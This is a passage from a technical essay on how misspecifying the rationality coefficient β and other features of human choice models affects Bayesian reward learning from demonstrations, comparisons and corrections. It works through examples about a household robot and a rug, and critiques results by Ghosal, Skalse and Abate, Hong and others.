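| Assumed β | Owner with one mistake in four answers | Owner with no mistakes in three answers |
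|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 43% |
| 1 | 61% | 45% |
| 3 | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 91% |
| 10 | 3% | 99% |

At a high β, increasing a reward's lead for the option the owner chose soon adds almost nothing to the fit, because the answer is already almost certain. A lead for the other option still worsens the fit in proportion to its size. The learner therefore chooses the reward with the smallest total disagreement with the owner's answers. For the first owner, this is the false reward, with a total of 0.6, compared with 1 for the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues describe this danger.

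At a low β, agreements and disagreements count equally, and the learner favours the reward that gives the owner's chosen options the largest total lead. This works for the first owner, for whom the total is 2 under the true reward and 0.4 under the false one. It fails for the second owner, for whom the total is 1.5 under the true reward and 3.5 under the false one, so the learner picks the wrong reward even though the owner answered every question correctly. This is a counterexample to Ghosal and colleagues' claim that a low β is still optimal when the person is perfectly rational and the prior probabilities are equal.

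Underestimating β is therefore not safe in principle. It added little regret in the simulations, but those used a particular grid, particular candidates and five pieces of feedback at a time. Designers who follow the advice to guess low are relying on that result more than on the propositions. Both failures in the table also depend on the candidates having a fixed size. If the learner could consider each reward at every size, the one that best fitted each owner's answers would be a scaled version of the true reward.

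### The most likely reward and the average reward

The learner in these simulations also acts on the posterior mean, whereas the argument that a wrong β is harmless applies to maximum-likelihood estimates. Milli and colleagues show that this difference matters in a model where a robot faces a series of unrelated decisions and a person gives it a noisy order in each one. A robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate takes the same actions whatever positive β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate, but the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean can change with β. Milli and colleagues prove that the posterior mean is the best estimate to act on when the model of the person is correct, though it is less robust to a wrong β than the maximum-likelihood estimate.

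A wrong β can change what a robot does because β determines how far the evidence shifts the robot's prior. Suppose a robot starts out 90% sure that crossing the rug has a reward 1 higher than going round, and 10% sure that going round has a reward 1 higher. The owner, whose true β is 3, goes round three times in a row. With β = 3, the probability that going round is better rises to 99.9%. With β = 0.5, it rises only to 33%, so a robot that maximizes expected reward still crosses the rug. A maximum-likelihood robot does not use the prior, so it goes round in both cases.

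This kind of harm from a low β can hardly arise in Ghosal and colleagues' grid. Their candidate rewards cover all directions evenly, so the average reward is close to zero before any feedback, and weak evidence is enough to give it a direction. When the assumed β is very small, each comparison pulls the average towards the features of the chosen path and away from those of the rejected one. As β shrinks, the average gets shorter but its direction approaches a fixed one, and only the direction matters for choosing a policy. That may be a large part of why underestimating β raised the squared error without raising regret. A designer whose prior already favours some rewards, perhaps because it comes from earlier users, can't count on the same protection.

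The simulations and the robustness theorems therefore don't contradict each other, because Ghosal and colleagues change the estimator and fix the reward's length, and either change is enough to make β matter. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study an intermediate case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward can have any length up to a known bound. They report that their guarantees still hold when the assumed temperature is wrong, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

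### A later test with demonstrations

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds newer evidence on which error is safer. Its method infers a distribution over the optimal Q-values from demonstrations, approximating it with normal distributions so that it can handle large problems. To test sensitivity, the researchers chose four values of β that produce behaviour ranging from random to optimal in a grid world. They generated expert demonstrations with each value and trained the learner on them under each of the four assumed values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds for each combination.

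With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a β somewhat lower than the expert's true one. With more demonstrations, the assumed β accounted for more of the variation in the results. Over the whole test, slightly underestimating β appeared better than overestimating it. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and a different kind of prior.

However, the test compares the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to the truly optimal action rather than measuring regret, so a better score need not mean a better policy. If the expert takes that action 90% of the time and the learner gives it 60%, the learner scores badly, but a robot that always takes the learner's most probable action still acts optimally.

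It is also odd that an underestimated β should beat the true one. In the paper's grid worlds, each state's reward comes from a normal distribution that the learner also uses as its prior. With a correct prior and the true β, exact Bayesian inference gives the highest true reward on average. The advantage of the underestimate probably comes from the normal approximation, the choice of measure or chance. If the approximation makes the learner too confident, for example, a lower β would partly correct for that, and the best setting would depend on the algorithm as well as the person. The test appears in supplementary material that, according to the paper, may not have been peer reviewed. For future work, the researchers suggest inferring β together with the Q-values so that the designer no longer has to guess it.

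## The view that no coefficient can represent systematic human error

Designers may guess β, fit it for each feedback type or infer it along with the reward, but in each case they assume that some value of β describes the person. Critics point out that many human mistakes follow a pattern. People plan only a few steps ahead, expect things to turn out well and misjudge how a machine will respond to its controls. These critics argue that the form of the choice model matters more than the value of β, because changing β cannot make a formula for random mistakes represent systematic ones.

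Suppose the reward of 2 for going round the rug arrives after four steps, and the reward of 1 for crossing it arrives after one. An impatient owner multiplies each reward by 0.7 for every step of delay. Going round is then worth 0.48 to the owner and crossing 0.7, so the owner usually crosses. At any positive β, a learner that does not model the impatience infers that crossing is better, because it treats the most frequent choice as the best one. More data makes the learner more confident in this ordering error.

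### Biases as changes to how a person plans

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured in simulation how much harm such mistakes do. They changed the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-function one part at a time.

| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks worse actions |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates or underestimates the chance of good outcomes |
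| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Sees large gains and losses as smaller than they are, and may weigh losses more heavily |
| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the highest reward along the way and not the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Undervalues later rewards or plans only a few steps ahead |

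In the model of optimism, the person multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω · value of the outcome) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot in the example succeeds in going round the rug only 40% of the time. With ω = 1, an owner who values success at 2 and failure at 0 believes that it succeeds 83% of the time, and so sends it round. A learner that knows the real odds must infer either that the owner values success at 2.5 or more, or that the choice was a slip.

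Chan and colleagues used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. Simulated people gave demonstrations of up to 30 steps, and a Bayesian learner calculated the exact posterior from them. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. If all 64 candidates are equally likely at first, a learner that ignores the demonstrations has a log loss of 4.2.

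A learner that assumed a Boltzmann person with β = 10 did far worse than one with the correct model of the bias. Chan and colleagues report that it could even do worse than the prior, so it would have been better to ignore the demonstrations. In one of their grid worlds, a person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

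This comparison changes both the form of the model and the value of β. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so some β always does at least as well as ignoring the data. A result worse than the prior therefore means that β = 10 was too high for those people, which is the error that Ghosal and colleagues warn about. Chan and colleagues did not test a fitted β, so their experiment can't show how much a better value would have narrowed the gap.

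Their other results support the case for better models more directly. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped, such as a low discount rate for a person who plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The impatient owner example shows how a learner can get the strength wrong and still do well. If it assumes a discount rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7, it infers rewards of 1.17 for going round and 0.88 for crossing, which are the wrong size but in the right order. If it assumes 0.9, it infers 0.73 and 0.78, and the order is wrong again.

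A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a planner that looked seven steps ahead drove similarly under all of them, and the learner's log loss stayed at 1.38, almost exactly the same as random guessing. A planner that looked three steps ahead drove differently under different rewards, which lowered the log loss to 0.69.

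### How far a small error in the model can mislead

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so the value of better models depends on whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for maximum-likelihood learners. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's choice to its probability under the model, and is zero when the two match. It measures the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, which also counts a harmless rescaling of the reward as an error.

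Their first theorem is that for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The error is this large even though the dataset consists of the person's most probable actions.

In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 0 favours low numbers, and a θ near 1 favours high ones. The person has a θ near 0 and follows the Boltzmann model, except that they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around one particular high number. The learner sees that number once and infers a θ near 1. If the interval lies around 0.99 and is a trillionth wide, the person's behaviour diverges from the model by only about 0.01, but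 they pick from the interval only about six times in 10,000. A dataset containing only that number would therefore almost never arise, even though the number has the highest probability density. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the example is adversarial and unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, so that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. It then limits the error in the reward:

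E[ ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions for the true reward, over the states that the person visits. The printed proof has a gap. It takes an average over choices made under the true reward and treats it as a divergence under the inferred reward, although only a divergence is certain not to be negative.

With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The learner returns the reward that fits best, and the true reward fits worse by at most D. Under strong concavity, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward, so the squared distance between the two rewards is at most 2D/c.

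The strength of this guarantee depends on c. For a single comparison at β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If reward gaps can range from −2 to 2, a divergence of 0.01 limits the error in the gap to 0.44. If they can range from −5 to 5, the limit is 1.7. If they can have any size, c is zero and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem therefore offers no protection against other errors for scale-free reward classes, which are the ones that can absorb a wrong β.

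Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for people with a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the environment. The limits grow in proportion to the person's error, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount rate of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the limit on D is 500. By comparison, a model that picks at random among five actions never diverges by more than 1.6 from anyone's behaviour.

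The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three grid worlds, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a goal when the person underestimated the risk of slipping or was short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, it inferred where the landing pad was from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the error in the learner's model of the person, and it did not jump suddenly.

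Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the game, who tended to crash because they failed to allow for gravity. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. But the learner had to infer only one number in each of these tests, which leaves much less room for mistakes than a reward with many features.

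### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs about the environment

For rewards without such restrictions, Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3.7 that the learner is not guaranteed to recover even the optimal policies if the assumed discount rate or dynamics (the probabilities of moving between states) differ from those behind the person's behaviour. This holds for nearly every natural model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model. The only exception for the discount rate is an environment where actions do not affect what happens next.

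Potential shaping is harmless only at the discount rate it was built for. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.99 may add 0.99 · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If the true rate is 0.9, this term includes an extra 0.09 · Φ(s′) for entering state s′. With Φ = 100 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, the learner adds a bonus of 9 for stepping on the rug.

A wrong model of the dynamics does similar damage. Suppose the learner believes that the robot's wheels slip half the time. Under that belief, adding 1 to the reward for a successful move and subtracting 1 for a slip does not change the expected reward. If the wheels really slip only 10% of the time, the same change adds 0.8 to the expected reward of each attempt.

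This applies to the impatient owner too. Even a learner given the owner's discount rate of 0.7 can't identify which of many reward functions the owner has, and a more patient robot might have to act differently depending on which one is right. The learner could infer the rewards of 2 and 1 only if it were also told that each reward comes at the end of its route.

Skalse and Abate's theorem and the bound from Hong and colleagues are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards can remove the problem. They also expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct policies, although the theorem doesn't cover this. They find their result surprising because designers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

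### Fitting β to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues reply that a fitted β is useful even when the person doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. In the same grid world, they simulated people with short-sightedness, extremal bias or optimism. These people chose with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1, but over values distorted by their bias, so no positive β described their behaviour correctly. Ghosal and colleagues kept the default and fitted learners, but this time gave the oracle the exact bias.

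With demonstrations, the fitted β led to lower regret than the default for short-sightedness and extremal bias, though regret was often still well above the oracle's. The fitted β made no difference for optimism, and regret rose as that bias grew stronger. For short-sighted people, it also helped with comparisons, but hardly at all with emergency stops.

They also simulated demonstrators who were both short-sighted and subject to extremal bias. Normalised regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the improvement over the default is fairly clear, but the difference between the fitted β and the true model could be noise.

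A default β of 1 is probably too high for these people, because their mistakes come on top of the Boltzmann noise. That would explain why a default of 0.5 worked better for short-sighted demonstrators, and it suggests that much of the benefit of fitting β came from avoiding overconfidence. The simulations therefore show that β matters when the model has the wrong form, but they don't show that the form is unimportant.

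To find out when fitting works, Ghosal and colleagues looked at two properties that one might expect to guarantee success. One is stability, meaning the fitted β is similar for different rewards, so a value from calibration tasks carries over to an unknown reward. The other is good fit, meaning a Boltzmann model with some candidate reward closely reproduces the biased behaviour. Short-sightedness had both properties. Optimism had a less stable β, and at its most extreme settings no candidate reward fitted well. This may be partly because optimism depends on the reward itself. If the owner valued success at 1 instead of 2, they would put the robot's chances at 64% instead of 83%.

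Neither a stable β nor a good fit is enough to recover the true reward. With a discount rate of 0.1, the fitted β barely varied and the Boltzmann model fitted almost perfectly, yet the learner did worse than the oracle because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. With extremal bias, β was stable at every strength, but the learner matched the oracle only where some candidates fitted clearly better than others.

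Even clear differences in fit don't help if the wrong candidate fits best. For example, a reward that ranks crossing above going round reproduces the impatient owner's choices exactly. The learner needs the true reward to fit better than the other candidates, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open which biases allow it to.

### What a fitted β means when the model is wrong

Fitting β on a calibration task selects the Boltzmann model closest to the person's behaviour in Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single set of options with known rewards, the fitted β is the value at which a Boltzmann chooser would earn the same average reward as the person. It therefore measures how much reward the person loses through mistakes, but not which mistakes they make.

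Suppose an owner is told that the three outcomes are worth 2, 1 and 0, but still crosses the rug every time out of habit. They earn 1 each time, the same as the average for choosing at random, so the fitted β is 0. The fitted model therefore predicts random choices, even though the owner's behaviour is completely predictable. If the owner instead crosses 60% of the time and goes round (worth 2) 40% of the time, they earn 1.4 on average and the fitted β is about 0.64.

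| Outcome | How often the owner chooses it | Prediction at the fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| Round the rug | 40% | 55% |
| Across the rug | 60% | 29% |
| Staying put | 0% | 15% |

The fitted model is wrong about the owner's favourite option. If this owner later demonstrates an unknown reward with the same habit, a maximum-likelihood learner that can choose any reward will rank crossing first at every positive β. A Bayesian learner using the low fitted β will stay closer to its prior than it would with a higher β. Fitting therefore limits the harm the bias can do, but it also discards information that a better model could use.

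Noise, bias and features missing from the reward can all produce a low fitted β, so the cause can't be inferred from the value alone. A single β is also not enough for a person whose bias varies from question to question.

### Overlooked options and habits

Sometimes the designer is wrong about which options the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, an owner who doesn't know about the way round the rug will cross it, and a learner that assumes the owner rejected the other route will infer the wrong preference between the two at any positive β.

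Freedman and colleagues simulated this in grid worlds with lava. When they generated the choice sets at random, the median regret was zero for every type of error they studied. Average regret was much higher when the best option was missing from the person's choices and the person's set and the robot's assumed set each had options that the other lacked. In the most extreme cases, the robot's estimate moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

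Evidence from real people also counts against the Boltzmann model in at least one setting. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, so the test measured only how well the model predicted each player's next action. It did no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts.

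Laidlaw and Dragan attribute this to habit. The Boltzmann model treats choices as independent when the reward is known, so past choices don't affect its predictions. If an owner with returns of 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 1 has crossed the rug four days in a row, the model still gives only a 24% chance that they will cross it on the fifth.

Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the formula to whole policies:

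P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. A person is likely to have a good policy, but may have a poor one and stick to it. The model starts from this distribution and updates it as it observes the person, so after several crossings it expects another. In Overcooked, it predicted players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on a large amount of human play, using only what it had seen of the current game.

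Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour either. This claim is too strong. By Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3.1, a Boltzmann learner finds the optimal policies whenever the best actions are also the most frequent, even if the model fits the behaviour poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their own model to improve reward learning, but they did not test this. Their model would still include β, but a wrong value could again be offset by rescaling the reward, because doubling the reward doubles J(π).

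## Whether the reward's scale is free to absorb the error

A learner can often make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, but not in Ghosal and colleagues' grid world, where every candidate reward had a length of 1. If a person's true β is 0.1 and the learner assumes 1, the reward that fits has a length of 0.1, which none of the candidates had.

### Fixing both the length and β

Doubling a reward's weights and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, so the value of β has no meaning until something else sets the length of the weights. For this reason, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, fix the length at 1 and infer β along with the direction of the weights. A low β then indicates that the robot's features explain the person badly. In one of their examples,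 a robot arm's features are the efficiency of its movements and the distances to a table and a laptop. The robot infers a high β from a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup close to the table. When the demonstration keeps the cup away from the person's body, and distance from the body is not among the features, the robot infers a low β and spreads its belief over all the candidate rewards.

A learner can fix either β or the reward's scale and infer the other. Which one it fixes is a convention, because the results are equivalent. The default learner in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations fixes both, which assumes a particular level of noise in the person's behavior, and that assumption can be false. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate β without a calibration reward. This is because the data can't determine both β and the scale, so exactly one number has to come from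 outside the data.

Skalse and Abate prove their guarantee only for choices that the assumed model can produce. With rewards of length 1, the product of β and the weights has length 0.1 for the person in the example and length 1 for the learner. As long as the comparisons distinguish the features, no reward on the list reproduces the person's choice probabilities. In their 2024 restatement, Skalse and Abate note that what a learner infers from data that is impossible under its model depends on the details of the algorithm. One can work out what a maximum-likelihood learner infers.

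### What the learner infers from comparisons

The following calculation is the author's own and does not come from the papers. Let b be the true β and a the assumed one, w* the true weights and w a candidate. In each comparison, the features of the two trajectories differ by a vector x, and the person picks the first trajectory with probability p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b w*·x)). With unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood learner minimises the average log loss

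L(w) = E[ log(1 + exp(a w·x)) − p(x) · a w·x ].

If the returns are close enough for every choice to be nearly even, two approximations hold: log(1 + exp(z)) ≈ log 2 + z/2 + z²/8, and p(x) ≈ 1/2 + b w*·x / 4. Putting them in and completing the square gives

L(w) ≈ constant + (1/8) · (a w − b w*)ᵀ Σ (a w − b w*),

where Σ = E[x xᵀ]. If the order of the two trajectories is random, Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which records how much each feature varies between the options and how the features vary together.

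A learner with free weights can bring the squared term to zero by choosing w = (b/a) w*, which is the harmless rescaling. A learner restricted to length 1 has to put a w on a sphere of radius a, while its target b w* lies on a sphere of radius b. It takes the point on its own sphere that is closest to the target, but closeness counts for more along features that vary a lot. For uncorrelated features with variances sᵢ², the solution is

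wᵢ = (b/a) · sᵢ² · w*ᵢ / (sᵢ² + μ),

with μ set so that w has length 1.

Suppose the owner of the rug gives a weight of 0.8 to staying off the rug and 0.6 to keeping it clean. The compared trajectories differ more in the time they spend on the rug (variance 1) than in the dirt they leave (variance 0.25). The table shows the weights the learner infers. Its last column gives a numerical solution of the exact problem, for a true β of 1 and normally distributed feature differences, as a check on the approximation.

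| Assumed β | Small-β approximation | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | (0.98, 0.18) | (0.98, 0.18) |
| Half the true β | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.94, 0.34) |
| The true β | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Double the true β | (0.48, 0.88) | (0.55, 0.84) |
| Growing without limit | does not apply | (0.31, 0.95) |

Doubling β reverses the order of the two weights. If the robot can spare the owner either one unit of time on the rug or one unit of dirt, it now avoids the dirt, and the owner loses 0.2. More data does not correct this error. By the approximation, an overestimate of about 23% makes the weights equal, and anything higher reverses their order.

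When the learner's β is doubled, the choices are noisier than its model predicts. Halving the weights would correct this, but their length is fixed at 1, so the learner puts the excess length on the feature that varies least, where it worsens the fit least. When β is too low, the weights would need to be longer than 1 to fit the choices, so the learner shifts weight to the feature that varies most.

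Whether overestimating or underestimating β does more damage depends on the true weights. Suppose the owner cares more about cleanliness, with weights of (0.6, 0.8). By the same approximation, doubling β gives (0.35, 0.94), which still puts cleanliness first, but halving it gives (0.82, 0.57), which reverses the order. So with unlimited data and rewards of fixed length, there is no general reason to guess a low β.

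A fixed length doesn't always cause an ordering error. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the nearest point on the sphere lies in the true direction, so a wrong β doesn't change the ordering. At the other extreme, suppose the options never differ in dirt. A learner with twice the true β can then fit the data perfectly by setting the first weight to its rescaled value of 0.4, but it has to give dirt a weight of 0.92 or −0.92 to reach length 1, and the comparisons don't determine the sign. A robot that later chooses between a clean route and a dirty one would act on a weight that comes entirely from the fixed length.

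The advice to guess low can be wrong if the designer sets a maximum length for the reward instead of an exact one. With plenty of data, overestimating β is then safe and underestimating it is dangerous. If the maximum is 1, a learner that assumes twice the true β can infer (0.4, 0.3), which is the true reward at half size. A learner that assumes half the true β would need (1.6, 1.2), which is too long, so it infers (0.95, 0.32) instead.

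These results describe a learner with unlimited comparisons, whereas Ghosal and colleagues gave their learner five answers and had it act on the posterior mean. Some of the regret they measured probably came from the tilt and some from giving five noisy answers too much weight, and their results don't separate the two. A comparison with a learner that used the default β and allowed rewards of any length would have been informative, because part of the benefit of fitting β may come from undoing the designers' own restriction on reward length.

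### A wrong β as a prior of the wrong width

A Gaussian prior is a softer way to control the size of a reward, because it makes large weights improbable without ruling them out. Suppose each weight has such a prior, centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The likelihood depends on the weights only through v = a · w, where a is the assumed β, and v has a prior with standard deviation a · τ. The learner's conclusions about v therefore depend on a and τ only through their product.

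A learner that assumes β = a when the true value is b, with a prior of width τ, infers weights b/a times those of a learner with the right β and a prior of width τ · a/b. The factor b/a only rescales the reward, but the change in prior width can alter the reward's direction. Apart from the rescaling, assuming twice the true β has the same effect as doubling the width of the prior the designer intended, and assuming half the true β has the same effect as halving it. This equivalence is exact for the whole posterior and holds for every feedback type in which β and the reward appear only as a product.

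How much the width matters depends on the amount of data. In the small-β approximation, n comparisons and the prior together give each weight a fraction

sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + 4 / (n · a² · τ²))

of its maximum-likelihood value. The table shows this fraction for the owner's two features with τ = 1.

| Assumed β | Rug, 5 comparisons | Dirt, 5 comparisons | Rug, 500 comparisons | Dirt, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
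| 0.5 | 24% | 7% | 97% | 89% |
| 1 | 56% | 24% | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 83% | 56% | nearly 100% | 99% |

The assumed β hardly matters with 500 comparisons, but it matters a great deal with five, and there a low value has an advantage. If the true β is 1, the maximum-likelihood weight on dirt has a standard error of about 1.8 after five comparisons, three times the true weight of 0.6. This approximation is rough for so little data, but an estimate with an error that large is mostly noise. A learner that assumes β = 2 keeps more than half of the estimate, while one that assumes β = 0.5 keeps 7% and relies on the better-measured weight for the rug.

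As the assumed β falls towards zero, the direction of the inferred weights approaches that of the average feature difference between the chosen and rejected options, which is a crude but stable estimate. As the assumed β rises, the prior loses influence and the learner approaches maximum likelihood, which may have no finite solution when there are only a few answers and which fits every mistake the person made.

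This helps to explain why underestimating β did so little harm in the simulations. The drawback is that a narrow prior biases the learner towards features that vary a lot. In the example, the true weight on dirt is 75% of the weight on the rug. A learner with β = 0.5 estimates this ratio at an average of 23% after five comparisons and 69% after 500.

Unlike a Gaussian prior, Ghosal and colleagues' grid of rewards gives every length other than 1 a probability of zero, which no amount of data can outweigh. More answers would therefore have reduced the sampling error of their default learner without removing any tilt.

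### Corrections and the cost of effort

Even with unlimited weights, something else in the model may fix the reward's scale. In some models of corrections, it is the effort of pushing the robot's arm. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) gives the person the reward

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²,

where φ holds the features of the task, θ their weights, u is the person's push and λ is a positive constant. The cost of effort expresses the person's wish to have the robot do the job without help. Bobu and colleagues include the same cost in their model of corrections, where β multiplies effort as well as the task features.

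A learner that knows λ can't fully make up for a wrong β. It would have to rescale θ and λ together, but only θ is free. Suppose the owner watches the robot and decides each time whether to step in. A light push that keeps it off the rug brings a gain of 1.2 and costs 0.2 in effort. Lifting it over a puddle, so that it doesn't carry dirt indoors, brings a gain of 1 and costs 1. With a true β of 1, the owner gives the push 73% of the time and lifts the robot half the time. The log-odds of stepping in are β times the gain minus the effort, so the learner infers

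inferred gain = k · true gain + (1 − k) · cost of effort, where k = true β / assumed β.

| Assumed β | Inferred gain from staying off the rug | Inferred gain from avoiding the puddle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Growing without limit | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With β = 2, the learner wrongly infers that the puddle matters more than the rug, even with unlimited data and weights that can take any size. It still reproduces the owner's choices perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of the error. The higher the assumed β, the closer each inferred gain comes to the effort of stepping in, because a learner that assumes near-perfect choices can explain an owner who only sometimes steps in only if the gain is close to the effort.

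This tilt does not occur in every model that penalizes effort. Suppose the person can push with any strength in any direction, and the features change in proportion to the push, so that φ changes by J · u for some matrix J. The Boltzmann distribution over pushes is then a normal distribution with mean Jᵀθ / (2λ), and β affects only how widely the pushes scatter around that mean. A maximum-likelihood learner therefore infers the same θ, including its scale, whatever β it assumes. The learner goes wrong in the puddle example because the owner has only two options each time, and how often they step in depends on β.

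A footnote in *Physical Interaction as Communication* suggests a remedy, which is to treat effort as another feature with λ as its weight. If the learner also infers λ, from pushes that differ enough in strength, a wrong β multiplies θ and λ by the same number, so the weights keep their proportions. But the learner can then no longer infer β from the data, which it can do when λ is known.

Any term with a known size can have the same effect as effort. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, for example, participants earned 250 points for reaching the goal, whatever the rewards for the four colours. A learner that treats this bonus as known can rescale the colour rewards but not the bonus, so a wrong β can change how it weighs the colours against the bonus.

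### The entropy bonus in demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues' printed model of demonstrations contains another term of fixed size, perhaps by accident. In the soft Q-function that Skalse and colleagues give, the bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of the person's policy, has a weight of 1/β. The first equation in Ghosal and colleagues' paper instead comes with the definition

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ],

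which gives entropy a weight of 1 at every β. The two versions agree only at β = 1. Multiplying the printed version through by β leaves a β in front of the entropy, so β no longer appears only next to the reward.

For example, a demonstrator with β = 10 can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a room with two exits, each with a reward of 0.5. Choosing between two equal exits has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69. With the correct weight, the demonstrator values the room at 0.57 and takes the reward of 1 about 99% of the time. In the printed version, the demonstrator values the room at 1.19 and takes the reward of 1 only 13% of the time.

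Under the printed equation, rescaling the rewards also fails to offset a change in β. Doubling both rewards and halving β from 2 to 1 should leave the choice probabilities unchanged, and with the correct weight the demonstrator takes the better reward 58% of the time before and after. With the printed equation, that share rises from 40% to 58%. If the designers implemented the equation as printed, a wrong β could therefore distort the reward inferred from demonstrations even if the candidates had no fixed length.

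The factor may be missing only from the text and not from the code. Either way, the omission can't be the main reason for the harm in the simulations, because comparisons and emergency stops don't use the soft Q-function and showed a similar pattern.

### When the size of the reward matters later

An agent that simply maximises the learned reward behaves the same way after a rescaling. Many agents do something else. In training a language model, designers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. If the penalty has weight c, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

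π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / c),

where π₀ is the earlier version. Here the reward's size matters, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the letter β for the weight c, which is a different quantity from the rationality coefficient.

Suppose the earlier model is equally likely to give three answers with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and c is 1. With the correct reward, the trained model gives the best answer 67% of the time. If the reward learner assumed twice the true β, the inferred rewards are half as large and the figure falls to 51%. If it assumed half the true β, they are twice as large and the figure rises to 87%. But larger rewards also amplify the effect of errors in the learned reward, which the penalty is meant to limit. Once there is enough data for the prior not to matter, assuming too low a β therefore weakens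 this protection. Designers can correct for this by tuning c separately for each learned reward, but not if they reuse a value from an earlier project.

The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that rescaling the reward also generally changes the policy of an agent that receives a fixed bonus for randomness.

The same problem arises when a designer combines the learned reward with a cost known from elsewhere. Suppose going round the rug is worth 1 more to the owner than crossing it, but the longer route uses electricity that the owner values at 0.6. The robot should go round, for a net gain of 0.4. If it learned the reward with twice the true β, it estimates the gain at 0.5, which is less than the cost of the electricity, and crosses the rug. With half the true β, it estimates the gain at 2 and would go round even if the electricity cost 1.5, more than the true gain. A designer can avoid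 both mistakes by including the electricity in the comparisons the owner answers and learning its weight with the others, so that a wrong β rescales the cost and the gain together.

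## What happens when feedback types with different noise are pooled

A learner can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, but it can do this only once, because demonstrations, comparisons and corrections all concern the same reward. With unlimited data and free weights, a learner that uses only feedback type i infers

kᵢ × true reward, where kᵢ = true βᵢ / assumed βᵢ.

If the factor kᵢ is the same for every feedback type, one rescaled reward fits all the feedback, so pooling does no harm however wrong the coefficients are. If the factors differ, the learned reward is a compromise between the types.

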